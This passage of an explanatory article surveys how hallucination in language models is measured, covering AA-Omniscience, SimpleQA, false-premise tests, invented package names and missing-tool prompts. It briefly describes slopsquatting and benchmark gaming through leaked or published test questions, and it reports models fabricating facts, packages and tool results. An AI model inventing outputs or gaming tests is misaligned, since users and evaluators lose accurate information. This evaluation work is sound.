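Here *n* is the denominator of the rate, which may be smaller than the number of questions. Model A's 24% wrong per question comes from 1,000 questions, so the interval runs from 21.4% to 26.6%. Its 80% wrong per miss comes from only 300 misses, so the interval is wider, from 75.5% to 84.5%. With 100 questions, the interval around 24% would run from about 16% to 32%.

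The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. A model that gets nothing wrong in 100 questions could still have a true error rate of about 3%.

Comparisons between models can be more precise if both models answer the same questions. If the tester treats model A's 24% and model B's 18% as results from separate samples, the interval for the difference is 2.4 to 9.6 percentage points. If both models were wrong on 120 of the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would narrow the interval to 3.4–8.6 points. Kalai and colleagues used a paired test of this kind to compare results on SimpleQA.

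Running the same questions again does not replace this calculation. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models, and the scores barely changed. Chance variation in a model's replies therefore matters little, but a different set of 6,000 questions could still give a different score. These intervals also do not account for the grader's mistakes, which need the separate correction described earlier.

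### The dispute over GPT-5.5

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience at the time, 57%. It also had one of the highest hallucination rates, 86%, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, rather than among all its answers. GPT-5.5 did not get 43% of the questions right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of 43%).

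*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also gives the hallucination rates and net scores of two competitors. A model's percentages of correct and wrong answers can be calculated from these two numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 has a net score (correct minus wrong) of 26 and a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of everything that isn't correct) of 36.18%. Solving the two equations gives about 46% correct and 20% wrong.

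| Score | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 46% | 55% |
| Wrong per question | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Wrong per attempt, without partial answers | 39% | 30% | 29% |
| Wrong per miss | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Net score | +20 | +26 | +33 |

GPT-5.5 does worse than both competitors on every measure of wrong answers, and with 6,000 questions the gaps are too large to be sampling error. But their size depends on the measure. Compared with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 gave 2.4 times as many wrong answers per miss, 1.9 times as many per question and 1.3 times as many per attempt.

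People disagree about which of these to call the "hallucination rate". In a Hacker News discussion that oshrimpton (2026) started, one commenter imagined two models that each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. One gets 50 right and has a rate of 40%, while the other gets 20 right and has a rate of 25%, even though they hallucinated equally often. Another commenter objected that 25% is misleading for the second model, since half of the answers it gave were wrong. Both points are correct and are good reasons to publish all three counts.

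AA-Omniscience doesn't allow web search, which GPT-5.5 can use in ordinary products, so the 86% is a poor guide to how often a user with search turned on will see a false answer. When an earlier OpenAI model, gpt-5-thinking, wrote biographies for FActScore, 3.7% of its claims were wrong in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, compared with 1.0% in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The 86% is still a fair basis for comparing models, because none of them could search during the test. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a model that misjudges its own knowledge may fail to search when it should.

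Another objection is that the test ignores hedging. This would explain the gap only if GPT-5.5 hedged much more than its competitors, and the published rates can't show whether it did. The test's instructions also told every model to answer only if it was confident, and said that abstaining was better than being wrong.

The April figures are no longer comparable with the current ones because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

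For someone choosing between the April models, the harm done by a wrong answer matters more than what the rate is called. GPT-5.5 got about 11 more questions in every 100 right than Claude Opus 4.7, and about 17 more wrong, so it was the better choice only if a wrong answer did less than about two-thirds as much harm as a correct one did good. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was almost as accurate as GPT-5.5 and gave far fewer wrong answers, so it would have been the better choice at almost any level of harm.

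## Fixed sets of factual questions

The most direct way to measure hallucination is to ask every model the same set of factual questions and count the wrong answers. These sets are usually closed-book tests of short, well-formed questions, each with one checkable answer and no misleading content.

### Making a question set

The builders of such a set usually go through five steps:

1. **Choose facts with one stable answer.** A country's first president is a suitable subject, but its current president isn't, because the answer will change.
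2. **Write the question so that only one answer fits.** A draft question for AA-Omniscience asked which case dealt with "remoteness of damage", the legal limit on which losses someone must pay for after breaking a contract. Many cases do, so the final version asks for one that the Privy Council, a court in London, decided in 2020.
3. **Verify the answer.** Ideally, a second person finds it independently, from different sources.
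4. **Filter for difficulty.** The builders try the questions on existing models and drop those that are too easy.
5. **Freeze the set.** If the questions stay the same, a result from March can be compared with one from October.

The fourth step, which filters for hard questions, has a large effect on the results. Suppose a model answers 95% of 10,000 draft questions correctly. If the builders keep the 500 questions it missed and only 500 of the others, its accuracy falls to 50%, although the model hasn't changed. A hallucination rate from a filtered set therefore applies to hard questions, and is usually much higher than the rate on ordinary ones. Filtering also lowers scores most for the models used to filter, since it selects for gaps in their knowledge. A model that knows just as little overall but has different gaps might score higher.

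### TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, was an early and influential set. Its 817 questions target popular misconceptions. One asks what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, which pass through the digestive system. For part of the set, the researchers dropped draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The researchers attributed this to larger models being better at imitating what people write, including their mistakes.

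TruthfulQA mostly measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rather than whether it makes up answers to fill gaps in its knowledge. Its questions and answers have also been online since 2021, so a high score today could come from memorizing them.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, is a better test of gaps in knowledge. OpenAI hired people to search the web for facts and write short questions about them. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. OpenAI also required that most questions had drawn at least one wrong answer from GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4o therefore got only about 38% of the final set right, and that score is a poor guide to how often it was right in ordinary use.

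As a last check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. After looking into the disagreements, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions had a real flaw, such as ambiguous wording or conflicting answers on different websites.

In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a selection of 1,000 questions from the original set. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, rechecked reference answers where sources disagreed, and revised the grader's instructions. The cleaner set is less than a quarter the size of the original, so its margin of error is about twice as wide.

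Models have improved a lot on these questions since 2024. Gemini 3 Pro scored 71% on the original SimpleQA in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, nearly double GPT-4o's score.

### AA-Omniscience

Newer sets are designed to be harder and closer to the questions that come up at work. The original 2025 version of AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis (2025) also divides the topics into 89 sub-topics, such as taxation and Python data libraries. Jackson and colleagues chose domains where people already use language models and exact facts matter. Together, these domains account for 44% of American wages.

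An automated program built on GPT-5 wrote most of this test. It took facts from official documentation and other recognized sources, turned them into questions, and revised or removed the weak ones, while people reviewed the results. For example, it removed an ambiguous question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a given price. It also removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last edited, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. The researchers tried every question on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough.

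The remaining questions are very specific. One is which county contained a 79-acre farm that was the subject of a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case, and another is which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first accepted an empty list as a particular setting. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first appeared in 2025, so a model with slightly older training data is at little disadvantage.

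Each model receives the name of the topic, the question and an instruction to give only the answer. The grader is a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched human graders better than the three other models the researchers tried. It is strict about version numbers, so "1.5" is wrong if the reference answer is "1.5.0". It is more lenient about some hedged replies. For example, if a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two people who might have, the grader counts the reply as an abstention. A model can therefore guess wrong without penalty if it first says outright that it doesn't know.

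In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. It led in law, software engineering and the humanities, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 led in health and in science. A model's rank could also vary a lot between domains. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, so someone choosing a model for one kind of work should look at the results for that domain.

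Among models whose size is public, larger ones answered more questions correctly but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Storing more facts and recognizing which facts are missing seem to be partly separate abilities.

### Why three different models lead

On 1 November 2026, a different model led on each of the three scores that Artificial Analysis publishes for version 1.1, the harder set that replaced the original in October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This rate is again the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

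These scores are enough to work out roughly what each model did with the questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | 2–4% | at least 50% |

The row for Gemini 4 Carbon adds up to 101% because of rounding. The row for Gemini 4 Argon gives only limits, which follow from its hallucination rate and its absence from the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 46.

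Claude Fable 5.1 answers nearly every question, so it has the most correct answers but also by far the most wrong ones. Per 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 9 fewer correct answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones than Claude Fable 5.1, so it scores higher if each wrong answer cancels a correct one. Gemini 4 Argon is wrong least often, but for at least half of the questions it gives neither a fully correct answer nor a wrong one.

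The scores can't show whether Gemini 4 Argon has learned fewer facts than Claude Fable 5.1 or only declines to answer more often. To find out, a tester would have to ask both models the same questions again and require an answer to each.

These results are also for products with particular settings, rather than bare models. The leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a "default fallback". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model warns that its cybersecurity safeguards block some harmless requests. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, switches to an older model, Opus 4.8, when necessary. If the leaderboard entry works the same way, an older model may have answered a few of the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 came out later in November, so the ranking may already have changed.

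### The sets that Anthropic uses

Developers also run fixed sets themselves and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards combine public sets with one of its own, 100Q-Hard, a small collection of difficult questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, gives these results:

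| Test | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard | Claude Mythos Preview | 60.1% |
| 100Q-Hard | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% |
| 100Q-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.2% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | 70.2% |
| AA-Omniscience, original version | Claude Mythos Preview | 70.8% |

Claude Mythos Preview was "unsure" on 12.9% of the questions in 100Q-Hard. If all its answers that were neither correct nor "unsure" were wrong, it was wrong on 27% of all questions and on about 31% of those it tried to answer. It did better than Claude Opus 4.6 but still invented a substantial number of answers.

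If the set has 100 questions, as its name suggests, the margin of error on 60.1% is nearly ten percentage points in either direction. That margin is small enough to show that Claude Mythos Preview did better than Claude Opus 4.6, but too large to rank Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 70.8% on AA-Omniscience isn't comparable with Claude Fable 5.1's 68%, because Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on the later version, which leaves out the easiest questions.

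Almost all of these questions are in English. AA-Omniscience is entirely in English and draws many of its sources from the United States and Britain, which Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation. Anthropic therefore also uses ECLeKTic, a Google dataset, to test factual hallucination in 12 languages. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. If an article existed only in Japanese, for example, a tester can ask about its subject in Spanish. A model that answers correctly in Japanese but invents an answer in Spanish has learned the fact but can't retrieve it in Spanish. An English-only set would miss this failure, and so would a multilingual set about world capitals, since every large Wikipedia covers those.

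### Asking more than once

The tests so far usually score one answer per question. A model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten can therefore seem always right or completely ignorant on that question, depending on which reply the tester gets. This has little effect on an average over thousands of questions, but it matters to someone who needs a correct answer every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of consistency with easy questions. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, released the test on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

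The researchers started from social media posts showing advanced models failing at simple tasks and wrote new questions of the same types. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a model to get wrong. They tried the questions four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once.

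The researchers then tested 18 models. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and each succeeded at least once in every family. But when models got credit for a family only if they were consistently right across it, these five averaged 85.8%. The gap was far larger for some other models. All 12 models in the paper's main comparison succeeded at least once in 98.5% or more of the families, but the worst was consistent on only 18.6%.

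Much of the fall in the best models' scores follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score mostly shows what a 3% error rate means for someone who relies on these models repeatedly, rather than revealing a new weakness. The weaker models' results are more informative, because these models can evidently do the tasks but often don't.

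Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, so it isn't primarily a test of invented facts. Most of the failures are more like miscounting the letters in "DEEPSEEK" than inventing a court ruling. But a tester could apply the same scoring to a factual set. A model that names the right ruling in three replies and an invented one in the fourth would fail the question, though it would usually get full marks if it were asked only once.

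### Leaked questions

Anyone with a fixed set of questions can repeat the test, every model answers the same questions, and an automatic grader can score the answers with little human work. But published questions can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can give the reference answer without having learned anything else about the subject, so its hallucination rate on the test will be lower than on similar questions it hasn't seen.

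SimpleQA is fully public, which makes contamination hard to avoid. Jackson and colleagues instead released only 10% of AA-Omniscience, or 600 questions, and kept the rest private. Artificial Analysis published those 600 partly to help developers build more reliable models, so some developers may well have trained on them.

If training on the public questions had raised scores, models should do better on those questions than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models when it launched version 1.1. The correlation between public and private net scores was 0.991, where 1 is perfect, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. The average difference is more useful here because if every model had gained ten points on the public questions, the average would show it but the correlation would still be nearly perfect. The comparison is good evidence against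 a widespread boost from the published questions.

The evidence is weaker for any single model. For a model with Claude Fable 5.1's mix of correct and wrong answers, a net score from 600 questions has a margin of error of about seven points in either direction. A developer could therefore gain three or four points from the public questions, and the difference would look like chance. One such model among 86 would also barely affect the correlation or the average.

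Another reason for caution is that Jackson and colleagues chose the original public questions so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set. If Artificial Analysis chose the public questions for version 1.1 in the same way, using some of the same models, the match for those models is weaker evidence than it appears.

The comparison also can't detect a leak of the private questions, because it only measures the difference between public and private scores. When Artificial Analysis tests a commercial model over the internet, the questions pass through the developer's servers. A developer that kept them could look up the answers and train on them, which would raise both scores together. These results therefore provide no evidence about whether any developer has done this.

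### Wrong reference answers and saturation

If a reference answer is wrong, the grader marks a model's true answer as a hallucination. Comparing public and private questions can't reveal this problem either, because wrong reference answers affect both alike.

Flawed questions matter most for the models that make the fewest errors. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were flawed. Jackson and colleagues don't give a figure for AA-Omniscience. If it were also 3%, and models gave the true answer to every flawed question they attempted, those answers would make up about an eighth of Claude Fable 5.1's answers marked wrong, but about two-fifths of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Gemini 4 Carbon's real error rate could then be much lower than its leaderboard rate.

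The grader's instructions can cause similar problems. In the examples given in AA-Omniscience's instructions, "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. Another example counts 1.75 metres as correct for someone who is 1.73 metres tall, although the instructions require numbers to match to the last significant figure. A few borderline answers could change the ranking of models with close scores, but not of models whose scores are far apart.

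A set is saturated when most models score so well on it that it no longer separates them. At that point, flawed questions account for a large part of the remaining errors. Saturation can come quickly. The questions in Humanity's First Exam date from May and June 2026, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on them in the six months before the exam's release. Google is already inviting the public to submit new questions that current models get wrong.

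Removing the easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did, restores the differences between models but makes progress harder to measure. The best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54 a year later, but the newer set is harder, so the 49-point rise probably understates the improvement. Each round of removal also makes the remaining questions less typical of what people ask.

### Obscure questions in unusual wording

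Questions about obscure facts, such as the county of a farm in a 1963 lawsuit, are useful because they show what a model does when it reaches the limits of its knowledge. The best models now answer easy questions well, so a set of those would produce few hallucinations and reveal little about this behaviour. But the resulting rate applies to obscure questions, and a model that invents a NumPy version may still be reliable about the basics of Python.

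AA-Omniscience reduces this problem by using facts from professional fields, but not every professional needs to remember such facts; a lawyer, for example, would look up the 1963 case.

The questions are also worded differently from most users' questions. Each question in AA-Omniscience contains all the necessary context and specifies the form of the answer, and the model is told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Someone typing into a chatbot may leave out the year, misspell a name and give no hint that "I don't know" would be welcome. Clean wording makes the answers easy to grade and the models easy to compare, but because of it a fixed set can't show how often a model would invent an answer if an ordinary user asked the same question.

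## Questions that have no true answer

A tester can ask a model about something that doesn't exist. Nobody has published a JavaScript package called express-fastrouter, so any detail the model gives about it is invented. The tester needs good evidence that the package doesn't exist, but doesn't need a reference answer. Such questions are also quick to write, so a tester can replace them before they end up in training data.

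A question can lack a true answer for four main reasons:

| Reason | Example prompt | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | "Use the package express-fastrouter to add fast routing to my Express app." | "I don't know of a package with that name. Express has its own router, and here is how to use it." |
| False premise | "In which year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" | "He won the 1921 physics prize, but mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect." |
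| Missing information | "A train leaves Paris at 9:00 and travels at 200 km/h. When does it arrive?" | "That depends on where it's going. Which station do you mean?" |
| Missing file or tool | "Run this script and tell me what it prints," sent to a model that can't run code | "I can't run code here, but you can run it yourself with this command." |

These reasons can overlap, since a question about an invented package also presupposes that the package exists. But the Einstein question differs because the user supplies the false statement, so a model that goes along with it may have invented nothing.

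### Made-up names

HalluLens, the 2025 benchmark mentioned earlier, includes a task built on made-up names. The researchers created some by mixing parts of the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They also had language models invent businesses, products and events, then searched the web to check that none existed. A model fails a question if it describes the thing as though it were real. The earlier test with made-up bacteria has the same design, but HalluLens covers more subjects, and its builders can generate new names for each run.

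AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, covers more kinds of unanswerable question. Its 20 datasets include questions that rest on false premises, leave out necessary information or have no known answer. The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Training a model to reason before it answers reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, possibly because this training mostly uses problems that have an answer and so gives the model little practice at recognizing ones that don't.

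### Impossible programming requests

In programming, an invented package name can be dangerous as well as wrong. If models often recommend the same nonexistent package, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it, an attack called slopsquatting.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) presents 270 programming requests that nobody can satisfy. Some name a package that doesn't exist, and others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. The grader, Claude Opus 4.6, gets a short memo with each request explaining why it can't be satisfied, so the grader doesn't have to work that out itself. Its grades matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses.

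The researchers tested 17 models with publicly available weights. On average, the models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. For the other 15%, they gave a sound response other than a refusal, such as correcting a misspelled package name. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

One request was for instructions on loading settings with dotenv-vault-lite, a package that doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated in response. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

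The rate depended heavily on what kind of thing was missing:

| Nonexistent item | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Crates (Rust packages) | 87% | 84% |
| C header files | 76% | 68% |
| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI modules (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Java APIs | 33% | 15% |

The npm figure comes from only 12 requests, and no category in the benchmark has more than 20, so small differences between rows mean little. But the gap between npm and Java is too large to dismiss. It may reflect how the two are organized. Anyone can publish an npm package, and there are millions of them, so almost any sensible name could be real.

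Larger models hallucinated much less often on questions about mathematical and other theoretical impossibilities. The rate fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For plausible things that don't exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This is probably because textbooks state which algorithms are impossible, but no text lists all the packages that nobody has written. The only sign that a package doesn't exist is that its name is missing from the model's training data, which is weak evidence because many real packages are obscure.

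The study's results are mixed on whether reasoning helps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size but doesn't reason first. This fits AbstentionBench's results. But the best model, MiniMax-M3, also reasons before it answers. On 28 of its 361 prompts, it reasoned for so long that it never answered. Dasu and colleagues counted these empty replies as hallucinations, which added about five percentage points to its rate.

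They also counted as hallucinations replies in which a model warned that a package might not exist and then wrote the code anyway. These made up about a fifth of all hallucinations. Counting only statements presented as fact lowers the overall rate from 54% to 44%, though the lower figure is approximate because the grader agreed with human labels on such finer distinctions only 67% of the time.

### How the request is framed

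Dasu and colleagues also used ten templates to vary the context of each request. The hallucination rate was highest when the user wanted an example for internal documentation (64%) or was modernizing a service (63%). It was lowest when the user asked a quick question (44%) or was learning the language (43%). Requests that mentioned a deadline or a technical lead had rates of 52% and 56%, so pressure on the user doesn't seem to be the main cause. The researchers think that models are more likely to comply when a task sounds as if someone has already approved it.

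Each request appeared in only one template, so part of the difference between templates could come from which requests were assigned to each. The researchers estimate the gap between the documentation template and the two lowest ones at 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. The order of the templates stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for request type. A stronger test would put every request through all ten templates.

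These results cover only models with public weights, and larger commercial models might do better. They are also of little use for judging an assistant that can look up package names before it answers. That check would catch many of the errors, but in 43% of the hallucinations the code could run and the false part was a comment, a name or an explanation, such as a claim that an ordinary function does something impossible.

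### False facts about real things

A tester can also insert a false fact about something real. Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) did this with 400 questions about health, finance and law in *AdversaRiskQA*. They took a true statement from a source such as a textbook or a database of checked medical claims, made it false, and put it before a related question. They introduced the false statement with a phrase such as "As we know", because earlier research had found that models are less likely to challenge a claim that is stated confidently.

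GPT-5-mini judged whether a reader of the reply would realize that the inserted fact was false. Of the six models, Qwen3 80B did best, averaging 94.7% after the researchers excluded empty and otherwise meaningless replies. GPT-5 also scored consistently well. In a separate experiment with longer answers from Qwen3 30B, the researchers found no significant link between an inserted falsehood and the accuracy of the rest of the text.

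This test measures whether a model corrects the user, which isn't quite the same as measuring whether it invents things. A reply that answers the question but ignores the user's false claim counts as a failure, even if every statement in it is true.

Replies that accept the false fact are also hard to interpret. Suppose a model is asked what year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, and it answers "1921". The tester can find out why by asking separately what he won the prize for. If the model answers that it was the photoelectric effect, it had the right information and went along with the user anyway. If it answers relativity, or doesn't know, it had no good reason to doubt the user and repeated a mistake rather than inventing one. Accepting the premise is therefore evidence of invention only when the tester has shown that the model knows the fact. Even then, it isn't confabulation,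 because the model had no gap in its knowledge to fill.

The separate question matters less when the model adds details of its own. If the model quoted the Nobel committee's praise for relativity, it would be inventing the quotation, regardless of what it knew about the prize.

Anthropic's false-premise test asks two questions about each of a set of made-up concepts, fictional theories and nonexistent research. The first asks directly whether it exists ("Does X exist?"), and the second assumes that it does ("How is X typically applied?"). Anthropic calls a model dishonest if it correctly rejects X the first time but answers as if X were real the second time. By this definition, a model that treated X as real both times would be wrong but not dishonest, so the result isn't a hallucination rate.

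According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview was honest on 80.0% of these questions, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The original chart's caption labels these percentages a "dishonesty rate", which would make Claude Mythos Preview the least honest of the three. A LessWrong post, *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card*, pointed out that the label was probably a mistake. Anthropic's text supports this reading, describing Claude Mythos Preview as the most consistent model and the most likely to reject a false premise.

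There is some evidence that a model can register that it is making something up. Anthropic examined Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, with a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short descriptions. In some conversations where the model invented facts, the descriptions called the content fabricated. Anthropic mostly used an early version of the model and looked only at conversations its monitoring had flagged as concerning, so the results don't show how common such cases are. They do suggest that some inventions aren't simply a failure to notice missing knowledge.

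### Missing tools and files

A model can also invent something about its own situation, such as the contents of a file it never received. Anthropic calls this an input hallucination and tested Claude Mythos Preview for it with two sets of 500 prompts. In the first, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for this. In the second, necessary context is missing. The user may mention an attachment that isn't there, refer to an earlier conversation that never happened or leave part of a template unfilled.

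Older models often wrote out a fake tool command followed by fake results. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of missing-tool prompts, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The caption on the chart of these results also has the wrong label, but Anthropic's text confirms that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate.

That comparison exaggerates the improvement because Anthropic chose prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairer baseline, since Anthropic didn't use it to select the prompts. It avoided hallucinating on 61.8% of them, so the improvement still looks substantial. When context was missing, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 93.8% of prompts, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier model.

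*Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scored 89.5% with missing tools and 91.8% with missing context. If Anthropic used the same number of prompts, the two-point difference from Claude Mythos Preview on missing context is within the margin of error. The scores are easy to misread. The article describes them as "input hallucination rates around 90 percent", but they are the rates at which the model did not hallucinate. It also compares them with OpenAI's rates of incorrect information, which measure something else.

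Newer results are harder to compare. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 has separate tests for false premises and missing context, but its report on Claude Opus 5 a month later has neither. Instead, another model conducts about 3,200 simulated investigations of Opus 5's behaviour, and a judge scores each one for several faults. One of these is input hallucination, which here means misrepresenting files, tool results or earlier messages. A model can do this even when the file is present, so the score doesn't measure the same thing as the missing-tool rate.

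Claude Opus 5 scored slightly worse than earlier models on this measure, but the difference was within expected noise. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs.

Anthropic tests a related problem by asking the model for a command for a program it didn't see in training. In the scenario, a teammate gives an example command that wouldn't have worked and asks for something similar. The model should read the program's documentation before running anything, rather than guess. Claude Opus 5 scored close to the maximum, so the test has little room left to measure improvement.

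Another variation is to leave a tool connected but make it fail. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with a broken search tool. A model with no search tool can learn to say that it can't search, but one with a broken tool has to detect that a particular search failed and tell the user.

### Odd names and names that turn out to be real

A model can do well on a test of made-up names by learning to reject any name that looks strange. The models in Dasu and colleagues' study hallucinated on only 14% of requests with a misspelled version of a real package name, but on 94% of those with a correctly spelled npm package that doesn't exist. A test with clumsy names would therefore make these models' hallucination rate look much lower than it is. Publishing the names could make the test even less accurate, because a developer could train a model to reject them without making it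 better at recognizing new ones.

Real names can also look invented. One species of the bacterium *Myxococcus* is named after Llanfairpwllgwyngyllgogerychwyrndrobwllllantysiliogogogoch, a village in Wales. A model that rejected every strange name would wrongly reject this one, but a test that used only invented species wouldn't detect the mistake.

A name invented for a test question may turn out to belong to something real. This is especially likely with people and small businesses, because many of them leave little trace online. An unused name can also be taken later, for example when someone publishes a software package under it, so testers should check the names again shortly before each run.

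An answer can be wrong even when the name it gives is real. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a Python package called pywfm for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals. A package with that name exists, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. A grader that only checked whether the name existed would have missed the error.

### Matched real questions

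A tester can include similar questions that do have an answer, so that a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything, as it could have with the made-up bacteria. Dasu and colleagues wrote 91 of these by making small changes to their impossible requests, such as replacing a nonexistent package with a real one that does the same job.

The 17 models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 possible requests, so the better models' low hallucination rates don't come from refusing everything. MiniMax-M3 also failed to answer 8 of its 91 possible requests because it used up its whole allowance for reasoning.

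Matched questions about real and invented packages should be similar in wording, and the package names should seem about equally familiar. If all the real packages are famous and all the invented ones sound obscure, a model can do well by trusting only famous names. Including obscure real packages would make this harder, but a model could then refuse to answer either because it doesn't know the package or because it is cautious, as in a factual test.

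Anthropic doesn't describe any matched prompts for its missing-tool test, but it could create them by sending the same 500 requests with the tool connected. A model that always claimed it couldn't run code would then fail half of the combined test. Anthropic also tests its models on programming tasks that require such tools, and this model would probably do badly on them. But those tasks differ from the 500 prompts, so they can't show whether a model has become too quick to claim that a tool is missing.

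## Everyday wording and real users' conversations

A tester can also use pairs to measure the effect of wording, by matching a clean question with a version that an ordinary user might type. Both versions have the same answer, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the wording.

### The paired battery

A tester can build and run such a battery in five steps:

1. Start with a clean question, such as "Which ocean is the Java Trench in?" (The answer is the Indian Ocean.)
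2. Write a colloquial variant. It can include slang, typing errors, a looser reference, chatty context or a remark about how confident the user feels, as in "hey quiz night q, im sure i used to know this, what ocean is that deep trench off java in".
3. Check that the correct answer hasn't changed, ideally by asking a second person to answer the variant without seeing the original.
4. Ask each version in a new conversation, with the same settings.
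5. Grade both replies by the same rules and compare them pair by pair.

*perturber* (2026), a service for rewording test questions, can make a question casual, academic, childlike or wordier, or add typing errors. Its documentation warns that rewording can also improve a model's accuracy. A tester therefore has to count improvements as well as declines.

Suppose a model answers 500 pairs and never abstains:

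| | Colloquial version right | Colloquial version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 360 | 40 |
| Clean version wrong | 15 | 85 |

The model gets 100 clean questions and 125 colloquial ones wrong, so its hallucination rate rises from 20% to 25%. To find out whether this could be chance, the tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 55 pairs where the two results differ. If wording had no effect, about half of these pairs should go each way. The test measures how far they depart from an even split:

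McNemar's statistic = (40 − 15)² ÷ (40 + 15) ≈ 11.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value as high as 11.4 less than 0.1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 2.1 to 7.9 percentage points. Without the pairing, the interval would be wide enough to include zero.

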